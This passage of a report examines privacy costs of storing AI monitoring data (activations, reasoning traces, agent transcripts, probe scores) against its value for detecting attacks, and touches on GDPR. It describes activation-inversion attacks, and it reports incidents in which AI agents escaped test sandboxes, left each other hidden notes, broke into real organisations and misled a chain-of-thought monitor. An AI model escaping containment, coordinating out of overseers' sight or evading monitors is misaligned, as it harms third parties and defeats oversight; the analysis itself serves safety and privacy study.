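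Von Strauss tested this on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 100,000 film reviews and web pages. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions in any model. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the deeper layers.

Even rounding activations to 4 bits may protect people very little. If two prompts share an activation, the attacker has two candidates instead of one, and most prompts in von Strauss's test shared an activation with no other prompt. He also compared only last-token activations, whereas an attacker with activations from every position could use the others to choose between the candidates. But he counted shared activations and did not try to recover any text, so his results can't show how much harder rounding makes the search. The 4-bit experiments by Nikolaou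 and colleagues can't show this either, because they rounded the model's weights and not the stored activations.

Shifting the activations by a fixed amount does not hide the text well either. Mishra and colleagues added a constant vector to every activation, a technique called steering that researchers use to change a model's behaviour. No token then matched exactly, and SIPIT failed at the first position. But when they chose the token whose activation was closest, they recovered most prompts exactly and got only a few tokens wrong in the rest.

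Random noise is harder to undo. In theory, SIPIT still works if the noise moves each activation by less than half the distance to the nearest wrong candidate. Dong and colleagues tested noise and other defences on Llama 3 8B against the attack that translates activations into text, and measured the damage to the model with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | Effect on the model | Effect on the attack |
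|---|---|---|
| Round the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits | None at 8 bits, slight at 4 | Almost none |
| Set 70% or more of the activation values to zero at random | Falls to about the level of guessing | Recovered text still similar in meaning |
| Add weak noise to the input embeddings (standard deviation 0.01) | MMLU score below 40% | Almost none |
| Add stronger noise to the input embeddings (0.05 or 0.1) | Falls to the level of guessing | Attack fails |
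| Add differential-privacy noise to the activations (ε = 5,000) | Mild loss | Almost none |

The last row shows that this noise was far from providing a useful guarantee. In differential privacy, a given result can be at most e^ε times as likely with one input as with another. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, but it has more than 2,000 digits when ε is 5,000, so the limit has no practical effect. Lowering ε requires more noise, and adding noise damaged the model before it stopped the attack.

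Token Basis Selection, the attack that adjusts embeddings to match the stored activations, recovered nothing meaningful at any noise level that Dong and colleagues tried. Noise would therefore hinder an attacker who has the weights but cannot train a translation model, though a provider could easily train one.

These results may be too pessimistic for safety monitoring. Dong and colleagues had to keep the noisy activations useful for the rest of the model, because in their setting another computer used them to finish the answer. A provider that stores activations for later investigation can answer the customer using the clean ones and add noise only to the saved copy. The saved copy then only has to be accurate enough to preserve the probe's score. A probe that averages over many tokens could tolerate quite a lot of noise, because random errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent,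 averaging over 100 tokens reduces the typical error to a tenth of that for a single token.

Some amount of noise might therefore hide the text but still let a probe work. Dong and colleagues did not test probes, so their experiment can't show whether such an amount exists. Even if it exists for one probe, the provider would have to choose the noise before knowing what future probes would look for, and the main reason to store activations is to run probes that do not exist yet.

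### Larger models and longer transcripts

The largest model in any of these attacks has 70 billion parameters, and the most capable commercial models may be much larger. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, Token Basis Selection recovered text more accurately from a larger model. With the same settings, it reached an F1 of 88 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 79 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's wider activations preserve more information. The attack on the larger model took about seven times as long and needed about ten times as much memory, but this would be less of an obstacle for a company that already runs such models than for a student.

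The injectivity proof also does not clearly cover the designs of some large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few selected parts of the network, and the selection changes abruptly, while the proof assumes a smooth function. SIPIT's basic procedure should still work, because an attacker can run the model on a candidate token and compare the result with the stored activations, but it would not have the same mathematical guarantee.

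The gap in length is larger. The longest prompt that Dong and colleagues report recovering had 4,112 tokens, while an agent's transcript can easily reach 100,000. At 55 seconds per token, SIPIT would need about two months to recover a transcript that long on one processor. An early mistake also spoils everything after it, because the attacker tests each later token against the wrong preceding text. But much of a transcript may be standard instructions that the attacker already knows and can skip, and an attacker looking for a name or a password does not need to recover the whole transcript.

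Only the developer or a cloud company that holds the weights could run the direct attacks at full scale on closed models such as Claude and GPT. Until one of them publishes such a test, customers should assume that stored activations for every token are as revealing as the conversation itself.

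## What reasoning traces, agent transcripts and monitor scores reveal

A provider that deletes its activations still has records that anyone with access can read. In the clinic's case, the patient sees only her own email and the agent's reply, but the provider may also have the agent's chain of thought, the rest of the transcript and the monitors' scores. Each of these can contain information that isn't in either message.

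Most research on these records is about whether private data leaks to outsiders, such as a stranger who gets a hospital's chatbot to repeat a patient's record. An employee or thief who opens the provider's logs doesn't need to trick the model, because the logs also contain whatever the model left out of its answer. A model can therefore reveal less to outsiders even as its logs become more sensitive.

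### Private data in the chain of thought

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in open models. They gave 13 models invented user profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions, and asked whether the model should share a particular detail in a particular situation. For example, a doctor may need to know someone's age, but a restaurant doesn't. They also instructed the models to replace personal details with placeholders while reasoning.

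The eight reasoning models rarely followed that instruction. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of its chains of thought, and the others did so in about 1% or fewer. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the chains contained real personal data, with most models at about half. In roughly three quarters of the leaks the researchers examined by hand, the model had recalled the one detail in the question. When they made three of the models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that respected privacy rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of chains containing private data rose by about 12.

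Reasoning traces can also expose data about people other than the user. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave newer open models the records of three invented people, one of whom was the user, and told the models never to pass on data about the other two. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of replies contained another person's data in the chain of thought but not in the answer. One small model, Olmo 3 7B Think, reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning did not significantly help any model.

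Some of this material reaches outsiders. Green and colleagues added a simple malicious instruction to the prompt and, in about 25% of cases, extracted private data from the reasoning that a similar attack on the prompt had missed. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that when agents talked to other agents, the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen models leaked more than the versions without reasoning, though one of the smaller models leaked a lot either way.

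Reasoning traces in a provider's logs add less privacy risk than these numbers suggest. In the experiments by Green and colleagues and by Otroshi Shahreza, the personal data was already in the prompt, so a provider that keeps the prompt learns little from a second copy in the chain of thought. Real agent sessions give a better idea of what the reasoning adds.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually send the chain of thought to the customer's software in encrypted form. The software sends it back with the next request, so the provider does not have to store it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that let the researchers read this encrypted reasoning. They used it on 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted publicly. In 4.9% of the sessions, the hidden reasoning contained at least one real secret or piece of personal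 information. Of 704 sensitive items from genuine users' sessions, 64 (9%) appeared nowhere in the visible chat. The researchers could no longer exploit the flaw after they reported it to the companies.

The model may have drawn those 64 items from its memory of earlier conversations, or users may have removed them from the visible text before posting. Nobody would have edited the provider's own copy like this, so the reasoning probably adds less than 9% there. The duplicates still matter when someone wants to delete a secret, because a copy can survive in the reasoning. When users asked agents to clean up a session, the agents created new copies by listing the secrets they had to remove. A company that keeps its own logs cannot edit out these copies, because it cannot read the encrypted blocks and can only delete them whole.

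All these counts cover details that somebody had supplied and leave out the conclusions a model draws for itself, such as the guess about the patient's heart. Those conclusions are what most distinguish a chain of thought from the conversation. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) comes closer to measuring them. It tested agents that collected fragments of information from several tools and could combine them into a sensitive conclusion. With reasoning on, four models revealed that conclusion in 81% of their final answers on average, compared with 89% with reasoning off. But in some of the cases where the final answer omitted the conclusion, the chain of thought contained it.

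Deleting the chain of thought but keeping the conversation may not permanently remove such conclusions. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that reconstruct a detailed chain of thought from the prompt, the answer and, if available, a summary of the reasoning. The reconstructions overlapped heavily with the originals. The tests covered maths, science and coding, but a capable model that read the patient's email would probably also work out that her heart was the concern.

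### Making the reasoning more discreet

Green and colleagues replaced personal details in the chain of thought before the models wrote their answers. The models' average score for usefulness fell by 8 points, while their score for privacy in the answer rose by only 3. A provider concerned about personal details in its logs could avoid most of that loss of usefulness by letting the model answer from the unedited reasoning and redacting only the saved copy.

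Another approach is to train the model to reason differently. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained six small open models to follow instructions while they reason. The training examples asked for reasoning in a certain format, for instance, or in the voice of Albert Einstein, and contained nothing about privacy. The idea was that a model that can follow those instructions can also follow one about personal data. On each of two privacy tests, the average score rose by about 22 points. The largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, went from 41 to 93 out of 100 on one of the tests, while the smallest got worse. The training also made the models less accurate at maths. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 45% of the problems before training and 28% afterwards.

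Such training may also make the reasoning less useful to monitors. Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning partly because it can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. If the clinic's agent learned to leave diagnoses out of its reasoning, a monitor might be unable to tell why the agent had looked for an earlier appointment. Redacting the saved copy after the monitor has read the original avoids this problem, provided the redaction works.

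### Other people's data in agent transcripts

A chat contains mostly what the user chose to type, but an agent transcript also contains whatever the agent's tools returned. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025), a tool for checking agents against privacy policies, separates the data an agent handles into what the user gives it, what it returns to the user, what it sends to outside services, and what it receives from them. Other people's information mostly arrives from those outside services.

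When an agent searches a mailbox, it retrieves messages that other people wrote, often with their phone numbers and earlier messages in the thread. An agent that operates a computer by taking screenshots also records any notification that pops up. The people who wrote these messages never accepted the AI provider's terms, and they usually don't know that an agent has read their messages. The mailbox owner's consent to those terms doesn't amount to consent from everyone who writes to that mailbox.

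*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test mailbox in which researchers had planted sensitive messages. Someone who did not own the mailbox asked an agent for emails, and the agent handed them over unredacted. The mailbox also held a thread with a secret about a third person. A more careful agent would have refused, but if it had opened the emails to decide, their text would still have entered the transcript.

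Agents also send sensitive data to third parties. Zheng and colleagues found that many agents, including ones built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process Social Security numbers through third-party tools. The numbers can then end up in the tool company's logs as well as the AI provider's.

Transcripts contain a lot about people, but they can omit what an agent did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent that checks a bibliography for invented references. Its transcript lists the agent's thoughts, the commands it ran and the results. But when an agent runs a script, the transcript shows a single command and none of the files the script opens. A script could upload a user's private keys to a stranger's server, and the transcript would show neither the keys nor the server.

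AgentSpy records every file that an agent's programs open and every server they contact. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of each component of an agent, along with times, locations and anonymised user identifiers, and acknowledges that such logs may contain personal information. Both approaches would give investigators better evidence, but they would also increase the amount of data stored about people.

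### How often transcripts contain secrets

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 coding sessions of a single developer. Text that looked like a password or an access token appeared in 16 sessions, in 1,326 of about 102,000 log records. A person typed only 44 of those records, and the other 97% were messages the agent wrote or inputs it passed to its tools. Agents tend to repeat a secret once they have it. The 208 matches most likely to be real involved just five different tokens.

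A much larger collection comes from Alias Robotics, which makes an agent for security testing. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, searched 230,935 of its session logs, but only the prompts. The results differ greatly from those for the single developer and for the hidden reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues decoded:

| Sessions | Where the researchers looked | Share of sessions with a match |
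|---|---|---|
| 45 from one developer | Prompts, agent's messages and tool inputs | 36% (text resembling credentials) |
| 6,708 that people had posted online | Hidden reasoning | 4.9% (real secrets or personal information) |
| 230,935 from users of a security agent | Prompts | 0.46% (credentials); 0.76% (internal server names and similar details) |

One developer's habits may explain part of the 36%. The 0.46% is probably far too low for whole transcripts, because it leaves out the agent's own messages and tool inputs, where Khan and K S found nearly all their matches. All three collections come largely from technical work, and there seems to be no comparable count for agents that handle mail and calendars. The sensitive content there would more often be about an illness or a divorce, and a search for strings that look like passwords can't find that.

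Alias Robotics collects the security logs unless the user opts out, and offers parts of the collection to partners and customers to reuse for training models. Mayoral-Vilches recommends a procedure for removing secrets, but describes it as a step for the recipients. The logs include real companies' server names, and the record of a tester's session can amount to a list of ways to break into a client's systems.

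### How well redaction works

A provider could use software to remove personal details and secrets from transcripts before saving them. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 redaction models on 200 documents, including emails and medical and legal texts. Large general-purpose models that edited the documents with tools did best, averaging 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model built for redaction, scored 0.58. Models lose points for removing harmless text as well as for missing sensitive text, so these scores can't be read as miss rates.

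The study also had 85 people redact parts of the documents. They missed about 10% of the items the researchers considered sensitive in any context. They removed about 48% of the items whose sensitivity depended on context, though some people removed nearly all of these and others almost none. When people disagree this much, it is hard to say what a correct redaction would be.

Small miss rates add up in a long transcript. If a redactor caught each sensitive item with 90% probability, and its misses were independent, it would catch every item in a 20-item transcript only about 12% of the time. At 99%, it would catch them all about 82% of the time. Transcripts are probably also harder to redact than ordinary documents, because the same detail can recur in code, error messages and reasoning, and may even appear in another language. Otroshi Shahreza found that most models reason in English and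 sometimes translate German, French or Italian records in the process. A search for the original French wording of a diagnosis would miss the English copy.

There is little direct testing of redaction on agent logs. An earlier draft of *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs, claimed perfect redaction. That figure was withdrawn because the test had never exercised the redaction, as the only planted secret was in a format that the scanner did not look for. Separate tests confirmed that the scanner removes three of the 14 key formats it supports, but for the other 11 they checked only that the rules existed. There is therefore still no miss rate for real agent transcripts.

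Khan and K S avoid most of the problem by not saving the text. Their system records which tool the agent used, a scrambled reference to the file, and whether the action succeeded. These records take up a fifth of the space of the original logs, and they found no credentials in them. A provider could tell from the records that an agent had deleted 500 files overnight, but not whether anyone had asked it to.

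It could also keep the text and replace each secret with a label for its type. A reviewer would then see that the agent had sent a GitHub token to an unfamiliar server, but would not see the token. This protects passwords much better than it protects the clinic's patient. Software can remove her name, but clinic staff might still recognise the woman whose chest pain came back after a change of medicine and who wanted to come in on Thursday.

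### What one score reveals

A monitor score contains far less information than a transcript. A 2-byte score can take at most 65,536 values, too few to identify even one token from a vocabulary of 128,000. But a provider can use a score only if it also records what the score measures and which account it belongs to. Someone who finds the label "self-harm" next to a person's account will draw a conclusion without reading the conversation, and may be wrong, because the user could be a novelist or a worried parent. The conversation could clear this up, but Anthropic's retention periods allow a score to be kept for years after the text is deleted.

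One experiment by Otroshi Shahreza shows how much a very short output can reveal. The user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, and the researcher ran each question on two versions of that person's record, one with the diagnosis and one without. With reasoning on, the model Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people with a diagnosis and 25% of those without. A refusal therefore raised the probability of a diagnosis from 50% to 75%. Redaction software that searches for names and numbers would find nothing to remove from that refusal.

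The alert category that OpenAI receives under Private Safety Processing is the same kind of label. It is less sensitive than a label on a personal account because it usually applies to a whole company, although for a one-person law firm there would be little difference.

### Scores for every token

The record is much larger if the provider saves scores for every token. With 50 probes and a transcript of 100,000 tokens, the scores would take 10 MB at 2 bytes per score, which is 25 times the size of the 0.4 MB of text. Each token would have 800 bits of scores, and about 17 bits are enough to identify a token, so the size of the record no longer rules out recovering the text.

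It is less clear whether the scores contain enough of the right information. Each simple probe measures an activation along a single direction, so 50 probes miss most of the information in an activation of 8,192 numbers. Probes for similar harms will also tend to give similar scores. But an attacker with both the model and the probes could search for each token much as with stored activations, keeping the candidate whose 50 scores match the stored ones. No published study appears to have tried this.

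The closest evidence comes from attacks on output probabilities, which a model assigns to every possible next token. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained a second model to guess the prompt from the probabilities for a single next token, and recovered 27% of prompts to Llama 2 7B exactly. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities from several steps of the answer, which raised the rate of exact recovery on one set of prompts from 17% to 60%.

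These attackers had much more information at each step than someone with probe scores would have, because Llama 2 gives 32,000 probabilities and the probes give 50 scores. However, they had to guess the whole prompt at once, while an attacker with scores for every token could check each guess before moving on. The results make recovery from scores plausible, but we can't tell from them how well it would work.

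A provider can easily avoid most of this risk by saving only each probe's highest or average score for the whole transcript. Those scores take up 100 bytes, enough to identify at most about 47 of the 100,000 tokens. Rounding scores to two decimal places would also help, because most harmless tokens would then probably score 0.00 on most of the probes.

### Monitors that write sentences

Some newer monitors translate activations into text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, instead of producing numbers. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, this is proving feasible, and such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The company's interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

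On the clinic's task, a monitor of this type might write that the user is an older woman who is probably having heart trouble. Anyone who opens the file can read such a sentence, which is not true of stored activations. The sentence may also contain a conclusion that appears in neither the conversation nor the chain of thought, and that conclusion may be false because the translations are not fully reliable. The patient can't correct it if she doesn't know it exists.

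Translations therefore need at least as much protection as the transcripts they describe, and the existing retention rules for monitor scores may not provide it. If a company applied those rules to a translation that described a patient, it could keep the description long after deleting her email. A provider could prevent this by having a second automated system read each translation immediately, save a yes or no, and delete the translation.

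## How much detection depends on stored history

A provider that saves only a yes or no from each monitor can still count how often its monitors flag an account, which is part of what supporters of archives want. It cannot compare a customer's requests from different days, or work out afterwards what an agent did and why. Those two tasks require stored content, so the value of an archive depends on how often they matter.

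### Counting flags

Suppose 10 million accounts each make 10 requests in a month, and 10 of the accounts belong to attackers whose requests are all malicious. A monitor flags 0.1% of harmless requests and has a 50% chance of flagging each malicious one. It will raise about 100,000 false alarms and 50 correct ones, so about one flag in 2,000 will be correct.

The provider could instead act only when an account collects three flags. There are 120 ways to pick three requests out of ten, and the chance that the monitor wrongly flags any particular three is 0.001³. An innocent account therefore has a chance of about 120 × 0.001³, or 1 in 8 million, of reaching three flags, which gives about one innocent account among the 10 million. The monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each of an attacker's ten requests, so an attacker reaches three flags 95% of the time, and the provider catches more than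 9 of the 10 attackers on average.

For this, the provider only has to store a one-byte count per account, which comes to 10 MB for all 10 million accounts. It doesn't have to store any prompts.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, but in practice they cluster on the same people. A security tester who breaks into systems with the owner's permission asks for much the same things as a criminal, week after week. Suppose 10,000 of the accounts belong to such testers and the monitor flags 30% of their requests, while its error rate for everyone else is 0.07%. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, but the three-flag rule now picks out about 6,200 innocent accounts.

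| Flags required | Attackers caught, on average (of 10) | Innocent accounts picked out, independent errors | Innocent accounts picked out, errors clustered on testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 99,600 | 79,400 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 450 | 8,700 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 1 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |

Raising the threshold does not solve this, because a threshold high enough to spare the testers also spares nearly all the attackers.

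Providers expect this sort of error. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for a model with unusually strong hacking skills and warns that they would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running agent tasks. Reading the testers' conversations would clear most testers, which is a real argument for keeping content. But a provider can also identify the testers in advance. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people through the Daybreak Blue access programme. A counter works much better for everyone else when the testers are on a separate list.

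A provider could also use the counter to decide whose content to keep. OpenAI has given its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. If the provider in the example started storing conversations only after an account's third flag, it would hold records for about 6,200 accounts instead of 10 million, but it would not have those accounts' earlier conversations.

Slow attackers are harder to catch by counting flags. If someone makes one malicious request every ten days, a 30-day count includes only three of them at a time, so the monitor has to flag three in a row. The chance of that in ten requests is 51%, so the provider would catch about five of the ten attackers. It could count flags over 100 days instead. A flag stored for 100 days can still damage someone's reputation, but it exposes far less than 100 days of conversations.

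Busy accounts are a worse problem. A company whose software makes 10,000 requests a day will get about ten false flags daily, so the provider would have to look for an unusual rise. If a thief used the company's stolen key for ten malicious requests, the monitor would flag about five of them, bringing the day's total to about 15. False flags alone would reach 15 or more on roughly one day in twelve, so the provider could easily miss the thief unless it looked at what the flagged requests contained or where they came from.

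### Linking requests that look harmless

Counting flags fails when no single step looks suspicious. If a monitor flags an attacker's requests no more often than anyone else's, the attacker has the same 1 in 8 million chance of reaching three flags as an innocent customer. In these cases, the provider needs some information about each request to compare with the others. This could be a summary or a list of topics instead of the full text, but then the monitor can link requests only by the details included there.

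How far back the monitor has to look depends on how long attacks last. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some examples. One group went from first access to bulk theft at a software company in hours. Another attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Criminals used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks, and a lone activist ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys.

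A week of history would cover the first two of these attacks, but it would help stop them only if the monitor read it within hours. The activist's campaign is a better argument for keeping 30 days of history. But the activist also switched between keys to blend in with the traffic of the keys' owners. If someone spreads ten requests evenly over five accounts, each account has only two, so a three-flag rule can never catch them. Keeping each account's records for longer would not help unless the provider also compared the accounts.

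### The operation against fifty organisations

The operation Pogorelec cited was an espionage campaign by Chinese-speaking operators against roughly 50 organisations. A lead AI agent passed work to many others running in parallel, so the requests from each of them showed only part of the job. The operators saved stolen passwords, target lists and standing instructions, and could resume the campaign in a later session.

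A monitor that read one request at a time could plausibly miss an attack like this. The saved files are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because a model does not remember earlier sessions by itself, and the operators had to supply the old material again whenever they wanted the model to use it. A session that included a list of targets and their stolen passwords would probably have looked suspicious on its own. The divided work is harder to detect, because an agent given one small technical task may never receive the list.

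Anthropic banned the accounts, but its case study does not explain what first drew its attention, how long the operation had been running by then, or which records revealed it. The investigators clearly had more than a count of flags, since they could describe the attackers' procedures step by step and knew what one attacker had produced in one month. Anthropic's ordinary retention rules, 30 days for API traffic and longer for anything flagged, were apparently enough for that. But the report covers only attacks that Anthropic caught, so it could not include any that went unnoticed until the records had expired.

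An earlier case followed the same order. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation against about 30 organisations that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Only after detecting it did the company investigate its scope and confirm a handful of successful break-ins. Records are useful at that stage even if a live monitor detected the operation, because the provider has to work out whom to warn.

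### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Companies have published much more about incidents in their own tests, which did not involve customers' conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report includes a timeline of the incident.

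An agent first wrote a file to an internal server for software packages on 20 April, and from May agents used the server to leave each other notes. By 26 May they had reached the internet through it, and around then an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Another alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in the next day, after it found Hugging Face passwords among their files and shared information with the company.

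OpenAI had signs of trouble 54 days before the alert that led it to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same missed chances to act. A longer archive would not have helped, because staff had seen the evidence and underestimated it.

The alerts came from ordinary security tools, not from a monitor that read the agents' prompts or reasoning. The tools detected an agent probing the network, a server failing, and unusual use of internal accounts. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, and at least nine days before the July alert. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and the page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

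The newer monitoring works mostly while the model runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that read the activations at every token and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which examine the reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. The company aims to alert someone within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem in another 30. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The investigators need the record of the task in progress, which may last a day or more, but not records of tasks from last month.

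OpenAI did need older records to explain what had happened. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems during one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If OpenAI had kept records from only the 30 days before the July alert, it would still have had those of the break-in but would have lost everything before 19 June, including the first notes and the first escape to the internet.

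Investigations also take time. A strict 30-day limit would have deleted the records of the break-in by the day OpenAI published its report, unless someone had set them aside. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They wrote 91 pages about that week. A short retention period can therefore support a detailed investigation if the company notices the incident in time and preserves the relevant records.

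### Incidents that Anthropic found in old transcripts

Anthropic's incidents are much stronger evidence for keeping records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 stored test runs on 23 July and the next day found three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

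In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts it had stored for months. Its first search had missed them, and staff came across them while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million internal transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

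| Incident (all in 2026) | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay | Would a 30-day archive still have held it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | About a week | Yes, but not its origins |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | About three months | No |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | About seven months | No |

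Anthropic also needed the full text to understand the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. It later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the stored transcript, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on with the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the behaviour reckless and the reasoning biased. It could not have run that experiment with only a counter or a record of actions without the chain of thought.

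Live monitoring might have made the search unnecessary. In later tests, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the classifiers on its commercial model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it found in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A separate monitor that reads chains of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this year's testing incidents in Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

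Monitors are easier to build for failures that have already happened, though. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted web forms it should not have, including a tip to a police department about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Agents often fill in forms for legitimate reasons, so a monitor that looks for hacking would probably miss this, but stored transcripts can be checked again later.

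### Test records and customers' records

The cases with the longest delays come from records that have little effect on customers' privacy. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on infrastructure with no access to customer data, and it generally stores transcripts of such tests anyway. These transcripts may still contain personal data, as in one incident where Claude downloaded user data in bulk from a real company. But a provider can keep its own test records for years, with tight limits on who may open them, and still delete the clinic's conversations after a month.

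An eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers went unnoticed for months on its contractors' traffic, and the same kind of failure could go unnoticed for months in a customer's account. This is a reasonable argument for keeping records longer, but no published account of an attack by a customer shows a provider finding something in traffic more than 30 days old that it could not have found earlier.

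Evidence sometimes survives outside the provider's records. In September 2026, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the site for about two months. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Outsiders benefit from a provider's archive only if the provider searches it and reports what it finds.

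### The missing comparison

Stored history plausibly helps a monitor catch attacks, but there seems to be no public test of how many it catches with and without that history, or with a week of it instead of a month. When Anthropic and OpenAI argued that some harm shows only across several requests, neither published a detection rate to support this.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the same announcement it gave no separate figure for the effect of letting monitors use context from several conversations. Its 2025 study of monitoring compared monitors that read different material, such as reasoning or actions, but didn't test how far back they read. In that study, OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about a finished answer made misbehaviour easier to detect. To do this, a provider has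 to keep the prompt, reasoning and answer until it asks the questions, which could be a few minutes later.

A provider could run the missing comparison on attacks it has already investigated. It would give the same monitor a single request, then a day, a week, 30 days and 90 days of history, adjusting the threshold each time to flag the same share of innocent accounts, and record how many attacks the monitor caught and how early. Known attacks are a biased sample because the provider's existing methods found them, so staff should also stage attacks, spread over different periods and accounts. Testing a simple counter that stores no content would show how much of the benefit depends on content. Without results like these, customers can't tell whether a 30-day archive catches anything that a one-week archive would miss.

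## What data protection law allows and what other laws require

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that stores personal data must be able to show that it needs them. A provider that keeps such data for 30 days therefore has a legal problem if it cannot say what it would miss by keeping them for only a week. Other laws require companies to keep logs, report incidents or preserve evidence of crimes, but most of these can be met with much less than a full transcript.

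The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. If the clinic in the earlier example were in Dublin and its AI provider in San Francisco, both would have to comply. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger.

### The GDPR's rules on storage

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most for an archive. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for a specific, stated purpose and bars later uses that are incompatible with it. Under data minimisation, the company may hold only the data it needs for that purpose. Storage limitation requires the company to delete or anonymise the data once they are no longer needed.

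"Safety" may be too vague to count as a specific purpose. In a 2013 opinion, Europe's data protection authorities gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a purpose that usually needs more detail. "Detecting cyberattacks that customers spread over several sessions" would probably be specific enough. A provider that stated this purpose could arguably use the transcripts to train a classifier for such attacks, but it would struggle to justify using them to make a chatbot less sycophantic.

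The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the storage limit to a Hungarian telecoms company, Digi, in 2022. After a server fault in 2018, Digi had copied customers' data into a test database to find and fix errors. The Court accepted that this could be compatible with the purpose for which Digi had collected the data. But Digi kept the database for about a year and a half, until an ethical hacker accessed the details of about 322,000 people. The Court ruled that a company may not keep such a copy longer than the tests and repairs require. The same reasoning would apply to a provider that sets transcripts aside for an investigation and forgets to delete them.

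### Who is responsible for the monitoring

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When the clinic uses an agent to book appointments, the clinic is the controller and the AI provider is its processor.

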